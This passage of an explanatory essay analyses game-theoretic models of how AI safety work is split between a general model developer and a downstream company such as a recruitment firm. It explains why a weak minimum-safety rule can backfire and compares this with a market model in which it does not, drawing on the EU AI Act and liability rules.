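The specialist moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it 0.5, while the cost of going slightly further is twice the amount it has already added. It therefore stops after adding 0.25. The generalist faces the same calculation and also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns:

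0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Both companies stop early because each pays the whole cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it. Giving the generalist a larger share increases its reason to work but reduces the specialist's, and when their costs are equal, final safety is 0.5 whatever the split.

### How a weak rule lowers safety

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The rule looks harmless because the companies already reach 0.5. But the generalist can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist's profit would be:

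0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049

This is barely above zero but better than abandoning the product, so the specialist does the work. The generalist earns half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops doing safety work, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

The fall is small because this floor is close to the original level. With these numbers, the generalist stops doing safety work if the specialist's floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, and final safety then equals the floor. A floor just above 0.375 would therefore reduce safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect.

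The companies might renegotiate their shares once they know about the rule. Laufer and colleagues calculate the revenue split that maximizes the companies' combined profit under the 0.49 floor. The generalist takes about 88% of the revenue (351/400) and does half of the safety work, so b0 is 0.245. The specialist breaks even. The division of effort is almost the same as without the rule, but final safety is still 0.49.

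They also prove that some weak minimum safety requirement for the specialist will backfire in any game of this kind where both companies share the revenue. In a version where companies can invest in performance as well as safety, a rule on the specialist alone led the generalist to work only on performance. The developer of a hiring model might similarly work on making the model faster and leave fairness to the recruitment companies.

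The AI Act could produce this situation from December 2027. The developer has to document its model, but the recruitment company is the one required to make the hiring tool fair and accurate. How strong that requirement is will depend largely on technical standards that the EU's standards bodies haven't finished. The risk is probably smaller than in the game, because the developer also sells its model to companies outside recruitment and would lose some of them if it neglected safety altogether.

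### Two floors, or a single firm

If the regulator requires a minimum safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules.

The companies could not reach this result with an informal promise. Once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. The generalist would expect this and hold back. Rules that bind both companies remove the problem, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some firms call for regulation. An enforceable contract could also remove it if the companies could measure each other's work.

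Laufer and colleagues do not work out what a single firm would do if it took both steps and kept all the revenue. Their formulas give the answer. The firm would maximise:

b1 − b0² − (b1 − b0)²

In this game, a developer that builds and sells the finished product itself would keep working on each step until a little more safety cost as much as it earned. It would stop at b0 = 0.5 and b1 = 1, doing as much safety work as two separate companies do under the two well-chosen floors. Its profit would be 0.5, equal to the two companies' combined profit under those floors.

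| Arrangement | b0 | Final safety, b1 | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist (own calculation) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| The same floor, after renegotiation | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist (own calculation) | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the generalist (own calculation) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
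| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A single firm (own calculation) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 in total | – |

A strict floor on the specialist alone also brings final safety to 1. The generalist then has to do some of the safety work, because otherwise the specialist would make a loss and drop the product. But the specialist does more than its efficient share and makes no profit. The case for regulating the generalist as well is therefore partly about who pays for safety. A recruitment company that only breaks even might not stay in business for long.

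### What the game leaves out

The assumption that buyers pay for safety is doubtful for a hiring tool. The supermarket chain buys the tool, but an unfair tool harms the rejected applicants, and the chain may not notice. If buyers pay only half as much for each unit of safety (r = 0.5), a single firm would stop at b0 = 0.25 and b1 = 0.5, no better than the two separate companies did when buyers paid in full. Combining the companies fixes the problem of shared revenue without making buyers care more about applicants.

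The profits also leave out harm to anyone other than the companies and their buyers. If each unit of safety also spared applicants harm worth 1, the best outcome for everyone together would be b0 = 1 and b1 = 2. A single firm would provide only half of each. Floors of 1 and 2 would force two companies to reach those levels but would leave both with no profit. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to regulate companies that operate their own AI, too. For example, California had to order Waymo, which runs its own taxis, off the state's freeways.

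Another assumption is that the two companies' efforts add up, so the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves undone. Often it cannot. A recruitment company, for example, has no way to retrain a hosted model that has learned to score applicants with career breaks lower. If the tool were instead only as safe as the weaker company's work, a generalist that did nothing would leave the specialist unable to meet its floor, and neither would have a product to sell. The generalist could no longer gain by stopping its safety work, so the rule would not backfire in this way.

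The game also makes the single firm look better than it should, because it adds up the efforts. A firm that was very bad at the specialist's step could still reach 0.5 by doing the generalist's step alone, which is as much as two competent companies achieve together without rules. In reality, a developer that knows nothing about recruitment might build a worse tool than a specialist would. The game also leaves out the possibility that the specialist undoes the generalist's work, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's emergency brakes.

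Finally, everybody in the game can see how safe the technology is. The specialist knows exactly what the generalist has done, and the regulator can tell 0.49 from 0.5. Real companies often can't see far along their supply chain, and nobody can measure a hiring tool's fairness so precisely. A regulator that wanted floors of 0.5 and 1 might end up enforcing very different ones, and a recruitment company might pass an inspection without making its tool any fairer.

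### A market with competing customers

The result that weak rules backfire also depends on how the companies bargain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one model provider that serves several competing firms and finds no backfiring. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the fines or lost reputation from such accidents, and they can reduce the accidents by training the model on more safety data. The provider bears none of these losses, but it can charge more for a safer model.

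In this market, a safety floor changes nothing if it is below the level the agencies would choose anyway. A higher floor raises safety, and the provider does at least as much work as before. Tsoy says this result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because they use simplified costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly.

The timing of the bargain probably explains much of it. In Laufer and colleagues' earlier game, the companies fix their shares first, so a generalist that does less work still collects its full share. In Tsoy's, the provider does its safety work before negotiating the fee. If it does too little, the agencies have more left to do and will pay less for the model. Tsoy's order seems closer to how companies buy existing AI models, since they can try one before signing. A long contract that covers future models is closer to Laufer and colleagues' game.

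Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, since it bears the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit in fees. Its incentive to invest grows with the number of customers because the same work makes the model safer for all of them. It also invests more if customers pay a fixed subscription than if they pay for each unit of text.

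A rule that applies only to the provider may improve safety less than it appears to. Suppose each agency wants a total of 100 units of safety work and the provider's work counts for 30, so the agency adds 70. If a regulator makes the provider do enough work to count for 50, the agency adds only 50, and its chatbot is no safer. The rule makes the chatbot safer only if it raises the provider's contribution above 100.

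Liability rules can have equally little effect. If a regulator divides existing accident liability between the provider and the agencies, the provider raises its fees to cover its share and nobody changes how much they invest. This assumes the companies negotiate the agencies' safety work together with the fee. Additional liability, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive may create for some suppliers, can raise investment if safety work would prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and the companies may invest less.

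Neither paper tests its game against data from real companies. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that competing firms are alike, and considers only everyday errors such as bad advice. We may therefore learn something from the results about a hiring tool, but not about the catastrophic risks that Article 55 and the American laws on frontier developers are meant to reduce.
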